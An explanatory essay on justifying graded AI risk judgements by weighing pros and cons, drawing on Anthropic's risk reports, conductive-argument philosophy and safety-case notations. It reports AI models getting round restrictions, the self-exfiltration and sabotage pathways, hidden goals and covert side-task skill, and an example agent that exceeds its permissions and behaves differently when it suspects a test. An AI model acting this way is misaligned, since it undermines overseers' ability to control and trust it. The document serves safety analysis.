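# Justifying graded AI safety judgements by weighing pros and cons

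## Graded safety judgements and arguments from pros and cons

A graded safety judgement places the risk from a system on an ordered scale, such as very low, low, moderate and high. Companies that build AI models now publish such grades for their own models, and outside reviewers comment on them. To assign a grade, someone usually has to weigh the facts for and against it, because a single measurement is seldom enough. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning, called conductive argument, since the 1970s.

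A recent example is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a small set of customers. The report covers misalignment, which here means the danger that the model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, does something that makes serious harm more likely later. It does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes by the model. The introduction consists of four core findings and the conclusion that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

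The findings do not come sorted. A fact that counts for or against a conclusion is a consideration; a pro counts for it and a con against it. Taking "the risk is very low" as the conclusion, the findings divide like this:

| Finding | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Mythos Preview appears to be the best-aligned model the company has released | It sometimes takes concerning actions to get round obstacles to a task |
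| Capability and use | | It is far more capable than earlier models, above all in software engineering and cybersecurity, which makes it better at getting round restrictions; people also give it more autonomy |
| Oversight | Monitoring and alignment assessment have improved since the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| Process | | The company found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security |

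Anthropic adds to the last con that the errors pose no significant risk at this level of capability. That remark answers the con, so counting it as a further pro would be a mistake. This leaves two pros and four cons (greater capability and greater autonomy are different facts), yet the verdict is still "very low". So either the pros carry more weight or Anthropic is relying on more than its summary contains.

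In the body of the report, Anthropic describes six pathways to harm, including sabotage of safety research and the model copying itself to an outside server. It also lists 21 mitigating factors and rates how much assurance each one gives. Eleven are rated "moderate" and ten "weak". Since none is rated higher, the "very low" risk grade has to come from their combined effect.

A consideration's weight is how much it counts in a particular case, and the same sort of consideration can have more weight in one case than in another. In earlier reports, Anthropic relied on the good record of previous models. It still does for Mythos Preview, but it gives that record less weight because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Anthropic also thinks Mythos Preview is better aligned than any model before it but still riskier, because a more capable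 model can do more harm when it goes wrong.

Anthropic treats a single step on the scale as important. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the same kind of risk at very low, "but not fully negligible". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card, or technical description, of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary gave alignment risk as "low" when the correct grade, given in the body, was "very low". In August the company raised its grade to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The next month, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A grade can therefore rise because the people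 who assign it trust their evidence less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August grade from outside the company for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Arguments for such verdicts appear in safety cases and risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A regulator or manager can accept or reject its conclusion. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its models, with a grade for each kind of risk. Anthropic is to publish one every three to six months under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the contents as factual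 information, threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions.

Risk reports and safety cases overlap in practice. The argument about Mythos Preview goes pathway by pathway, much as it might in a safety case, and Anthropic expects a strong case against each of the six pathways to give fairly high assurance about the rest. The document is a risk report because it concludes by placing the risk on a scale.

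### Wellman's conduction and Govier's revision

The philosopher Carl Wellman introduced the term "conduction" in *Challenge and Response* (1971), a book about justification in ethics. Wellman argued that people can justify a moral conclusion about a particular case by citing the relevant facts of the case, as they often do, without deriving the conclusion from a general principle.

*A critical examination and development of Wellman's theory of conductive argument* (Blair and Hample, 2011) quotes the full definition of conduction, which has four conditions: the conclusion is about an individual case, the reasoner draws it "non-conclusively", the premises are about that same case, and the reasoner does not appeal to other cases. Conduction differs from deduction because true premises do not guarantee its conclusion, and from analogy because it does not appeal to other cases. *Wellman And Govier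 On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (Fischer, 2010) explains the name as a "bringing together" of independent reasons, as a conductor brings together an orchestra.

Wellman described three patterns, and ICAR's *Conductive Argument*, a dictionary entry from a French research laboratory, reproduces the homely examples that go with them:

- **One reason for the conclusion.** You ought to help a man because of his kindness to you.
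- **Several reasons for it.** You ought to take your son to a film because you promised, the film is good and your afternoon is free.
- **Reasons for it and against it.** Your lawn needs cutting, but the film is ideal for children and leaves the cinema tomorrow, so you ought to take your son.

Wellman did not think these patterns were equally basic. Someone who gives one reason could nearly always have given others, and someone who gives several has usually left out something on the other side. For that reason, Blair and Hample would reserve "conductive" for the pattern with both pros and cons. In plain words, the form they give is that some considerations support the conclusion, others support its denial, and the former outweigh the latter, so the conclusion holds, other things being equal.

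The outweighing step is the on-balance claim that the pros outweigh the cons by enough to support the conclusion. Most disagreement ends up being about this claim. In one of Wellman's examples, a piece of music is beautiful because of its dynamic quality and its ending, despite a certain dissonance. ICAR reverses the judgement, calling the piece ugly because of its dissonance, despite its dynamic quality and its ending. Both speakers accept the same facts about the music. A reader of the Mythos Preview summary could likewise grant all four findings and conclude that, although the model is the best aligned so far, its skill at getting round restrictions keeps the risk above "very low". Anthropic would have to answer this reader by defending the weights, not by repeating the findings, and how anyone finds those weights is itself a hard question.

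Trudy Govier, the philosopher who did most to make Wellman's idea known, changed the definition in two ways. Govier (1987), in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, dropped the restriction to individual cases, arguing that separate facts can support a general conclusion just as well. The second change, which Hitchcock (2013) points out in *Appeals to Considerations*, is that Govier's 2011 definition uses "non-conclusive" to describe how each premise bears on the conclusion, whereas Wellman applied it to the inference as a whole.

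The first of these changes matters in practice for AI because Anthropic appeals to the record of earlier models. That is an appeal to other cases, so it would not belong in a conductive argument under Wellman's wording, but under Govier's it can stand beside the other pros. The shift to single premises also matters, because it means a critic should take the considerations one at a time and ask whether each is relevant to the conclusion. In wording close to Govier's, a pros-and-cons argument is one in which each consideration bears separately on the conclusion and none settles it.

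Arguments that appeal to criteria or to pros and cons are common. In samples of real reasoning that Hitchcock had classified earlier, they made up 28% of the arguments from books in a university library and 49% of those from calls to radio talk shows. But people rarely say how strong they think their support is. Only five of the fifty arguments from the library books had a qualified conclusion. Risk reports are unusual because Anthropic attaches phrases such as "moderate confidence" to its intermediate conclusions and a grade to the final one.

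### Separate and joint support

Support is separate, or what philosophers also call convergent, when each premise would still count if the others were gone. In the argument about the film, suppose your son releases you from the promise. The conclusion still has some support, because the film is still good and your afternoon is still free.

Support is joint, or linked, when the premises support the conclusion only together. The Mythos Preview report contains an example. Anthropic's testers found no sign of hidden goals, but this is reassuring only if the model also lacks the skill to hide such goals from testers. Otherwise, one would expect the same result from a well-meaning model and a capable deceiver.

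Anthropic supports the premise about skill with tests in which the model must complete a secret side task without giving itself away. In one of them, on transcripts with long written reasoning, the success rate was about 3.8%, which is still low but up from about 0% for the previous model. If the rate keeps rising in later models, every clean alignment test will provide less assurance, even if the alignment results stay the same. Listing "no hidden goals found" and "poor at keeping secrets" as two independent pros would obscure this dependence.

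Anthropic's overall argument is less vulnerable to a single weak point. Harm occurs only if the model attempts something harmful and succeeds, and the company assesses these two conditions separately. A reason to think that either condition will not be met therefore counts towards low risk on its own. For example, evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage still supports a judgement of low risk if the monitoring turns out to be poor.

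### Status and outcome

Hitchcock would define conductive argument more narrowly than Govier does. On his account, the conclusion of such an argument gives its subject a status, and the considerations make up that status rather than being evidence of some hidden fact. In one of his examples, a hotel reviewer mentions the setting, the cleanliness of the beach and other features, and concludes that the resort is worth going back to. Philosophers call such a status "supervenient" because two resorts that are alike in every relevant feature cannot differ in whether they are worth a second visit.

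A woman might infer from a late period and several other signs that she is probably pregnant. Two women could have all the same signs when only one of them is pregnant, and a test would show which. The signs are evidence of a condition, but whether it exists doesn't depend on them. Hitchcock groups predictions with this case, including those that add up causes to forecast an effect. It eventually becomes clear whether the effect has occurred, whatever anyone thought of the causes. We also learn from experience which causes are relevant, whereas we work out what makes a hotel worth returning to largely by thinking about what ought to count.

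The wording of an argument is a poor guide to which sort it is. Hitchcock searched the web for "therefore on balance" and found an argument that someone's positive HIV test was on balance probably a false alarm, because the person had little risk of exposure. That argument weighed probabilities. A central quantity in such calculations is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. There is no such ratio when a clean beach is given as a reason why a hotel is worth another visit.

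Govier counts causal claims and economic forecasts as possible conclusions of conductive arguments, but Hitchcock excludes them. Whichever definition we use, the conclusions Hitchcock excludes differ in kind from those he accepts, and this difference is directly relevant to safety grades.

"Acceptably safe" is a status that depends on how probable the harm is, how bad it would be, whether anyone could undo it, who would bear it and what the system is good for. Two systems that matched in all of those respects could not differ in acceptability. By contrast, "the system will cause serious damage this year" predicts an outcome that could differ between two systems with identical test records, and that will be known by the end of the year.

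The claim "the risk is low" combines an estimate of how probable various harms are with a judgement that such a probability, for harms of that severity, deserves the word "low". Evidence bears on the estimate as symptoms bear on whether someone is pregnant. The judgement also depends on what is at stake, so a one-in-a-thousand chance might be low for losing an afternoon's work and very high for losing a life. This combination also explains why events never quite settle whether a grade was right. If damage occurs in a system graded "low", the grade may still have been reasonable, since improbable things happen, and a year without damage does not vindicate it.

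The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has both kinds of claim. One heading is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which concerns a fact that evidence can only indicate. Another is that expected harm from known misalignment "is low", which combines an estimate with a standard. A third is that the threat modelling "is sufficient", which attributes a status to it.

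The weight of evidence about an outcome depends on how much more often that evidence would turn up if the system were safe than if it were dangerous. This test doesn't apply to reasons for accepting a risk. If a system saves its users a great deal of time, a given chance of damage may be easier to accept, but the chance itself doesn't change. A company that listed the time saved among its pros for "the risk is low" would get a better grade for a system that was no less dangerous. The opposite mistake is to treat a long clean record as evidence of what chance of damage people should accept.

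### The coding-agent example

In an invented example, a company plans to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision. It expects to give the agent about 100,000 tasks over six months, and it must grade the risk that the agent does serious damage. Its staff have collected four pros and three cons.

- **P1.** The agent did no serious damage in 20,000 pilot tasks.
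- **P2.** It did none in 400 test scenarios.
- **P3.** A person checks each change before it takes effect.
- **P4.** The previous model ran for eight months without serious damage.
- **C1.** The pilot tasks were routine.
- **C2.** In 12 of the pilot tasks the agent exceeded its permissions, harmlessly.
- **C3.** In 30 of the test scenarios the agent said that it might be being tested.

None of the pros is conclusive, including P1. A fault that causes serious damage once in 50,000 tasks on average would have about two chances in three of never appearing in the pilot's 20,000 tasks. The company expects to run five times as many tasks in the six months, so it should expect such a fault to cause serious damage about twice.

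The pros also support the conclusion in different ways. P1 and P2 are signs, since they record what the agent did when people were watching. P3 is a cause, because a careful check would stop some damage whether or not the agent were trustworthy. P4 concerns another model, and it supports a low grade only together with the premise that the new model resembles the old one in the ways that matter. Anthropic found it could rely less on that premise when the capability gap widened.

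Of the cons, only C2 counts directly against a low grade. Twelve cases in 20,000 tasks is a small share, but at that rate 100,000 tasks would produce about 60, and the next case might not be harmless. The behaviour looks like a mild form of what Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview.

C1 and C3 are instead undercutters. A defeater is a doubt that, if it holds, removes or weakens the support an argument gives. An undercutter is a defeater that attacks the link between a consideration and the conclusion, not the conclusion itself. Routine tasks are not dangerous, but C1 makes it doubtful that a clean pilot is much evidence about harder work. C3 undercuts P2 in the same way, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and this agent voiced that suspicion in 7.5% of the scenarios. If the company withdrew P1 from its argument, C1 would have nothing left to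 attack, but C2 would be unaffected.

Hitchcock works out that, on Govier's analysis, an argument of this form contains one claim of relevance for each pro and each con, plus the claim that the pros suffice in spite of the cons. The company's argument therefore contains eight claims. A critic can challenge any of them, although C1 and C3 each target another consideration, so their claims of relevance need rewording.

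All seven facts bear on how likely serious damage is, but not on how bad it would be, whether backups could reverse it, or what the company would lose by not using the agent. The company will need to answer at least some of those questions before it can call any probability low.

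## Choosing a structure for the argument

The company in the coding-agent example has four pros and three cons, but it has not yet arranged them into an argument. People who write safety arguments use several structures, which differ most in how they treat the cons. Some have an obvious place for a fact that counts against the conclusion, while others require the writer to leave it out or replace it with a claim that the problem is under control. Engineers and philosophers also disagree about how strongly the facts, taken together, must support the conclusion.

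### Toulmin's model

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model of argument that later influenced the engineers who developed safety cases. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains its six elements. (An assurance case is like a safety case, but its top claim may concern some other property, such as security.) One of Toulmin's examples is about a Swede named Petersen. With an invented backing and rebuttal, it goes like this:

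- **Claim.** Petersen is not a Roman Catholic.
- **Grounds**, the evidence for the claim. Petersen is a Swede.
- **Warrant**, the rule that connects the grounds to the claim. Scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics.
- **Backing**, the support for the warrant. Church membership figures show this.
- **Qualifier**, the strength of the claim. "Almost certainly."
- **Rebuttal**, a circumstance in which the step may fail. Petersen's parents came from Poland.

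If the company takes the clean pilot (P1) as its grounds, its warrant is that an agent that did no damage in many tasks will rarely do any in similar ones. C1, that the pilot tasks were routine, is a rebuttal because the warrant may not cover harder work. C3 is similarly a rebuttal to the inference from the test scenarios. So despite their name, Toulmin's rebuttals are often what the previous section called undercutters.

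C2 is harder to place because the 12 tasks in which the agent exceeded its permissions are evidence for the opposite conclusion, rather than an exception to a rule about clean records. The company could soften its qualifier from "almost certainly" to "probably", but a reader who saw only "probably" would not know the reason for the doubt.

Rushby observes that writers of safety cases seem not to use Toulmin's qualifier, even when they accept steps that are uncertain. Anthropic's "moderate confidence" is such a qualifier, so anyone who redrew its argument as a standard safety case would have to put the phrase elsewhere.

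### Two safety notations

Engineers mostly draw their arguments in either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard. Both start from a top claim, divide it into subclaims and end in evidence. GSN users call the claims goals, the reasoning between them strategies, and the evidence solutions. Rushby finds the two much alike apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more stress on a written justification for each step. GSN is well established in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 indicating that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

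Writers of these diagrams usually deal with a hazard by claiming that the developers have controlled it and putting evidence underneath. GSN gained symbols for objections in 2021, when ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* listed "Dialectic" among the changes. *Dialectic Extension*, a page from a software tool's manual, explains that a counter goal or counter solution challenges another element. If the challenge succeeds, the writer can mark the challenged element, or a link between two elements, as defeated.

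Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) draw unanswered doubts in red in the CAE diagrams of *Assurance 2.0*. Once the developers have dealt with a doubt, they reword its claim as a positive one and colour it blue. Someone who saw only the finished diagram would read, for example, that the method of judging test results is sound, and might not learn that anyone had doubted it.

Both devices treat an objection as either succeeding or failing. Some argument software also allows weights. In Carneades, a system Rushby describes, a conclusion meets the "preponderance of evidence" standard if at least one surviving pro outweighs every surviving con. That rule compares considerations one at a time, so several modest pros never add up to a strong one. It would be a poor fit for Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, where the grade depends on the combined effect of many modest factors.

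### The coding-agent example in two diagrams

In GSN, the company could argue that dangerous changes are rare and that the person who checks the changes stops most of them:

- **Goal 1.** The risk of serious damage over the six months is low.
  - **Goal 2.** The agent rarely proposes a change that would do serious damage.
    - *Solutions:* the pilot record (P1), the test results (P2) and the previous model's record (P4).
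    - *Counter solution, against Goal 2:* the log of 12 tasks in which the agent exceeded its permissions (C2).
    - *Counter goal, against the link from P1:* the pilot tasks were routine (C1).
    - *Counter goal, against the link from P2:* the agent may have recognised the tests (C3).
  - **Goal 3.** The reviewer stops most of the dangerous changes.
    - *Solution:* the checking procedure (P3).

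In this layout, Goal 3 has almost nothing under it, which was easy to miss in the plain list of pros. This is because the company has a procedure but no figure for how many dangerous changes the reviewer would catch. The company also has to decide where P1 belongs. If someone was already checking every change during the pilot, the clean record reflects the agent and the reviewer together, so it supports Goal 1 directly.

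C1 and C3 are correctly placed on the links they weaken, but C2 fits less well. Its twelve harmless cases in 20,000 tasks are not enough to defeat Goal 2, but if the company marks the goal as undefeated, C2 has no effect. The diagram also doesn't show why three solutions, two of them on weakened links, are enough for Goal 2.

In Govier's diagram, each consideration has its own arrow to the conclusion. The company would draw four arrows for the pros and mark the arrows for the cons as counting against the verdict. C2 would then bear directly on the verdict, as the pros do. The diagram also shows that three pros would remain if the company withdrew P4.

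C1 and C3 cause the difficulty here because they are undercutters. Xie (2020), in *The Notion of On-balance Premise Reconsidered*, argues that an undercutter supports neither the conclusion nor its opposite, so nobody can weigh it against the pros. In Xie's example, the argument is that you should take your son to a film because it is ideal for children, and the objection is that he dislikes popular children's films. The example is debatable because his dislike is also a direct reason not to go. C1 is a purer case, and to diagram it correctly the company would have to draw an arrow from C1 to the arrow that starts at P1.

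P3 and P1 also have the same kind of arrow in Govier's diagram, although P3 is a cause and P1 is only a sign. And the company would have to join P4 to the premise that the two models are alike.

### Rushby's case for deductive steps

Neither diagram shows why the considerations are sufficient. Rushby's proposal is meant to leave no such gap between claims. It depends on the difference between a deductive step, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and an inductive one, in which they only support it.

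Rushby distinguishes two kinds of step in an argument. The first kind goes from evidence to a claim, such as from test results to "dangerous changes are rare", and here Rushby allows weighing. Each item of evidence supports the claim to some degree, several items support it more, and when their combined weight passes a threshold, the claim counts as a "settled fact". The second kind goes from claims to other claims. Rushby calls these reasoning steps and wants all of them to be deductive.

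The main argument for requiring subclaims to guarantee a conclusion is that writers cannot estimate how much doubt remains when the subclaims merely suggest it. If nobody can imagine a further claim that would guarantee the conclusion, the step is fallacious. If there is such a claim, writers who know anything about it ought to state it. Writers who have not stated it must therefore be ignorant of it, and so have no basis for estimating the doubt it leaves.

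Rushby also argues that deductive steps give reviewers a definite task, which is to decide whether the subclaims really imply the claim. Safety cases are often too large for anyone to grasp whole, but deductive steps can be checked one at a time. With inductive steps, writers are tempted to keep adding supporting claims "just in case", and they have no way of telling when they have enough. Rushby adds that writers who commit themselves to a definite list of conditions provoke sharper criticism than writers who admit that there may be others.

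One objection Rushby considers is that deductive steps are very hard to construct. Rushby replies that this may just reflect how hard the task is, and that if the subclaims a deductive step needs have poor evidence, the developers should change the system's design. Another objection, from the philosophy of science, is that perhaps no list of conditions is ever complete. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. Rushby grants that calling a list complete is philosophical hubris, but sees no practical gain in calling every step inductive when nobody can measure what the list leaves out.

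Bloomfield and Rushby later turned these ideas into a method. Where the subclaims do not guarantee the claim, the writers add a side claim, for example that the list of hazards is complete, and find evidence for it. Early in development, they may fill the gap with a claim worded "something missing here", whose lack of evidence keeps the defect visible to everyone. They must also look for defeaters and answer each one, either by showing that it is mistaken or changing the system or the argument. The method is a little more lenient than Rushby's earlier recommendation, because it allows inductive steps where "strictly necessary" and lets some doubts remain if the developers have examined them and made a conscious decision about them.

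Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the benefit with the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so they tighten the claim to N successes in a row and no failures at any other time. The company should likewise check whether the 20,000 tasks in P1 were the whole pilot or only the part that went well.

### Where the demand works and where it fails

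The argument about the gap is too hasty. In Toulmin's example, the missing claim is that Petersen is not one of the few Catholic Swedes. We know exactly what that claim is, and although we can't confirm it, we can estimate how doubtful it is from the proportion of Swedes who are Catholic. Rushby could reply that the conclusion should then be about a probability, which would follow from the proportion if we knew nothing else about Petersen. That reply is fair whenever we have a number to put in the conclusion.

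Part of the company's argument can meet the demand. Suppose Goal 2 were that the agent proposes a dangerous change in at most one task in 50,000, and Goal 3 that the reviewer stops nine in ten of these changes. Over 100,000 tasks, the company should then expect at most two dangerous changes and 0.2 incidents of serious damage. This step is arithmetic, so someone reviewing the argument can check it without knowing anything about the pilot. It also shows which figures the company still needs. If the company can't find evidence for "nine in ten", it could follow Rushby's advice and change the design, perhaps by denying the agent access to anything that backups cannot restore.

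The step from "0.2 expected incidents" to "the risk is low" would be deductive too if the company already had a rule that fewer than 0.5 expected incidents of a given severity counts as low. Without such a rule, someone has to judge whether the risk is low, because that also depends on what is at stake.

Wellman thought it a mistake to turn such judgements into deductions by adding an unstated rule. The argument that you ought to help a man because he has been kind to you becomes deductive if you add the rule that everyone ought always to help anyone who has been kind to them. But that rule is too strong, and adding it obscures the fact that the original argument was never conclusive. Possin (2016), who does not believe that conductive arguments are a useful category, replies in *Conductive Arguments* that the unstated premise need not be universal. That may be right, but a premise about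 what people generally ought to do does not guarantee the conclusion, so it doesn't give Rushby the deductive step he wants.

Rushby accepts that the case against deductive logic has some appeal in ethics and aesthetics, where people may dispute the whole basis of a debate, but says that the doubts in assurance concern our ignorance of the world. This is plausible for aircraft, because regulators have largely settled what a system must achieve. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has no comparable standards from which developers could derive safety requirements. A developer grading its own model therefore has to decide what "low" requires as well as whether the model meets it, and the first decision is closer to ethics than to engineering.

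C2 is another problem for the rule that writers must answer every defeater. The company can't show that C2 is mistaken, because the agent did exceed its permissions. It can tighten the permissions, which would be sensible, or knowingly accept the doubt. But Bloomfield and Rushby allow a doubt to remain only if it would not change the conclusion, and it is hard to see how the company could show that without weighing C2 against the pros.

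If a step stays inductive after hard scrutiny, Rushby's fallback is to treat it like a step from evidence and weigh everything beneath it together. This removes the subclaims and leaves only the evidence. That loss seems avoidable for the top step of a graded judgement, because the company can keep its subclaims, weigh them openly and label the step as a weighing. Rushby recommends such labels for any case that is not fully deductive.

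There is little evidence that deductive form prevents mistakes. Rushby cites a study in which Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three published assurance cases they examined. None of the three had a deductive argument, so the study can't show whether deductive cases contain fewer fallacies. Rushby also reports that many university students accept this invalid argument: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. Software can catch an error like that, but it can't check whether the premises are true.

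### The on-balance claim as a premise

The philosopher Hans Hansen proposed a structure that seems to satisfy both sides. As Xie sets it out, the argument has these parts:

1. Each pro is a separate premise.
2. A further premise is that the pros together outweigh the cons together.
3. The conclusion follows "even though" the cons are true.

Hansen adds the second part, the on-balance claim, because a list of pros and cons without a judgement of their relative strength shows only that there are reasons on both sides. Govier accepted the point and included an on-balance judgement in a new model of these arguments in *More on counter-considerations* (2011).

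Possin makes two objections. First, the pros can outweigh the cons and still be too weak to justify the conclusion. If the pros make a conclusion 0.2 probable and the cons make its denial 0.1 probable, the pros are stronger, but nobody should accept the conclusion. The previous section's definition of the on-balance claim avoids this problem by including the words "by enough".

The second objection comes from a story by Lewis Carroll, in which Achilles tries to make a Tortoise accept a conclusion from Euclid. The Tortoise grants the premises but not that the conclusion follows from them. Achilles adds that as another premise, but the Tortoise then asks why the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on forever. Possin thinks the on-balance premise starts the same regress, since it is unnecessary for someone who can already see that the pros are sufficient and doesn't help someone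 who can't. Hansen answered that the on-balance premise is a claim about one particular argument, whereas a regress needs a general rule of inference. But Possin points out that the premise Achilles added was also about one particular argument.

Possin seems right that the premise is not a further reason for the conclusion. It may still be worth writing down in a safety case, because it gives the authors a definite claim to defend, which reviewers can reject. Possin allows that such a claim is as open to assessment as the other premises.

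Xie's point about undercutters also means that the company should first reduce the weight of P1 and P2 in light of C1 and C3, and then compare the remaining weight with C2, rather than weigh all three cons against the pros at once.

Even a careful on-balance claim has a serious drawback. Adding it as a premise makes the step to the conclusion deductive, but only because the premise contains the whole judgement. Any doubt about the step becomes doubt about the premise, and none of the company's seven facts establishes how much the others weigh. An unsupported on-balance claim is Bloomfield and Rushby's "something missing here", worded more confidently. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion followed would approve the argument without examining the part most likely to be wrong.

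The company can make the burden easier to inspect by dividing it between two smaller claims:

- **At Goal 2.** P1, P2 and P4, after allowance for C1 and C3, outweigh C2 by enough to show that dangerous changes occur in at most one task in 50,000.
- **At Goal 1.** An expected 0.2 incidents, of the severity the company foresees, is a low risk.

The claim at Goal 2 already looks doubtful, because a fault with that frequency would probably not have appeared in the pilot. A critic can dispute this claim with facts about the agent. Another critic could accept every figure and still dispute the claim at Goal 1, because they think even one lost customer database would be too many.

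Van Laar (2014), in *Arguments that take Counter-considerations into Account*, finds at least six ways to respond fully to a con, one of which is the pros-and-cons argument. Van Laar would drop the on-balance claim that the pros outweigh the cons and have the arguer claim only that the truth of the con does not make the conclusion false. This is too weak for a graded judgement. The company could say that C2 does not make "low" false, but it could say the same of "very low", so it would have no reason to choose one over the other.

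### Proposals for AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues treat two 2024 papers as the starting point for safety cases about frontier AI. In one, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it from causing one, it would not try to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. In the other, Buhl and colleagues described the components of a safety case and distinguished arguments that estimate risk directly from arguments that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Later researchers built on these ideas, for example in a template for arguing that a model cannot give much help with cyberattacks.

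In the coding agent example, Goal 3 is a control argument and Goal 2 is roughly an argument that the agent can be trusted. These categories help the company decide what evidence to collect, but they do not determine how much weight to give a partly effective check when the agent is only partly trustworthy.

In 2025, Habli and colleagues at York proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It covers the whole system in its setting, including the people and organisations around the model, and addresses safety together with other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. The safety case therefore includes trade-offs between values, which a deductive step can handle only after someone has decided which are acceptable.

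Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and listed ten types of argument, each with the kind of reasoning it mainly uses:

| Reasoning | Types of argument |
|---|---|
| Deductive | Every layer of protection meets its criteria; several independent barriers exist; the developer follows a recognised framework; controls restrict the system; the model itself is incapable of the harm or refuses to do it |
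| Deductive or statistical | The system is reliable and tolerates faults |
| Inductive or statistical | The system does no worse than a baseline |
| Statistical | The estimated risk is below a threshold |
| By analogy | The system resembles one already judged safe |
| From the best explanation | The developers found and removed the cause of a failure |

Half of the types are purely deductive, and none is a weighing of pros and cons. But several of the deductive ones contain a weighing that someone has already done. In the example for frameworks, the premises are that a system follows the developer's safety framework and that no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. The conclusion follows, but the second premise, like a bare on-balance claim, assumes nearly everything in question.

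Another example describes a document-evaluation system with four layers of protection. The example concludes that the system is safe partly because it passed more than 95% of its fairness and robustness tests and only approved users can change it. This argument is deductive only if someone has already decided that 95% is sufficient. The incapability argument has a different weakness, because Lee and colleagues support it partly with a model's refusals "across tested scenarios", and those refusals cannot make a conclusion about untested scenarios certain.

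Lee and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They found that studies often claim a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is or setting a threshold for what is acceptable. They require users of their templates to state any comparators and thresholds. This would make the hidden judgement explicit, but users would still need to defend it.

### The York criticism

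Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that most of this work uses the term "safety case" without adopting the practice it refers to. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and update it until they retire the system, whereas the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy. They say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests are one part of the argument for an aircraft's safety, but AI developers tend to offer the absence of bad results as the core of their argument.

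This is a strong criticism of the company's argument. P1, P2 and P4 all report that damage did not happen, and only P3 describes something the company did to prevent it. The argument doesn't cover how the developer trained the agent, why the agent exceeds its permissions or what the company will monitor once the six months begin. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in the studies they reviewed, at most a tenth of which linked their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

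Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how people use the notations. In one published CAE argument, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks has evidence directly beneath it and no argument to connect the two. A reader can't tell why the evidence is supposed to be enough, and an unsupported on-balance claim has the same problem.

Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers should look at a "risk case", a case for danger, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object, less convincingly, that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But safety engineers are not unanimous, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something similar, in which a separate team might write a "countercase" against the top claim. The idea is attractive for a graded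 judgement because someone who wants the cons to prevail would argue them.

Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN argument, with the top goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They place two dangers beneath this goal, that the model only pretends to share its developer's aims and that it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under each danger they put controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, so the argument covers the system's whole life, as they recommend. But they call these two of many possible dangers, so controlling them does not guarantee the top goal. Bloomfield and Rushby would require a side claim that the list is complete. The top goal is also absolute, whereas the companies' grades are not, and the argument as Feakins and colleagues describe it contains no cons. A developer who wanted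 to conclude that the risk is "low" rather than "very low" would have to add the cons and the weighing.

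## Collecting considerations and testing each one

Before anyone compares weights, the company has to know that its lists of pros and cons are sound. A false pro or an overlooked con will distort the verdict, however careful the weighing is.

### Govier's nine questions

In *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999), Govier gave nine questions for evaluating a pros-and-cons argument, which Hitchcock reproduces. In plain words they are:

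1. Is it reasonable to believe the pros?
2. Is each pro, taken by itself, relevant to the conclusion?
3. How strong a reason is each relevant pro?
4. How strong is the support from all the pros together?
5. Which cons does the arguer acknowledge?
6. Which further cons can the critic add?
7. How strong is each con?
8. How strongly do all the cons together count against the conclusion?
9. Given the answers to 4 and 8, how much support does the conclusion have on balance?

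Hitchcock points out that Govier asks whether the pros are true but never whether the acknowledged cons are. This is easy to overlook because people usually credit someone who admits a weakness with candour and don't check the admission. But a con can overstate or understate a problem. C2, for example, comes from a log of 12 tasks in which the agent exceeded its permissions. The true number is lower if an engineer had approved some of those actions without updating the settings, and may be much higher if the log records only the attempts that the system blocked.

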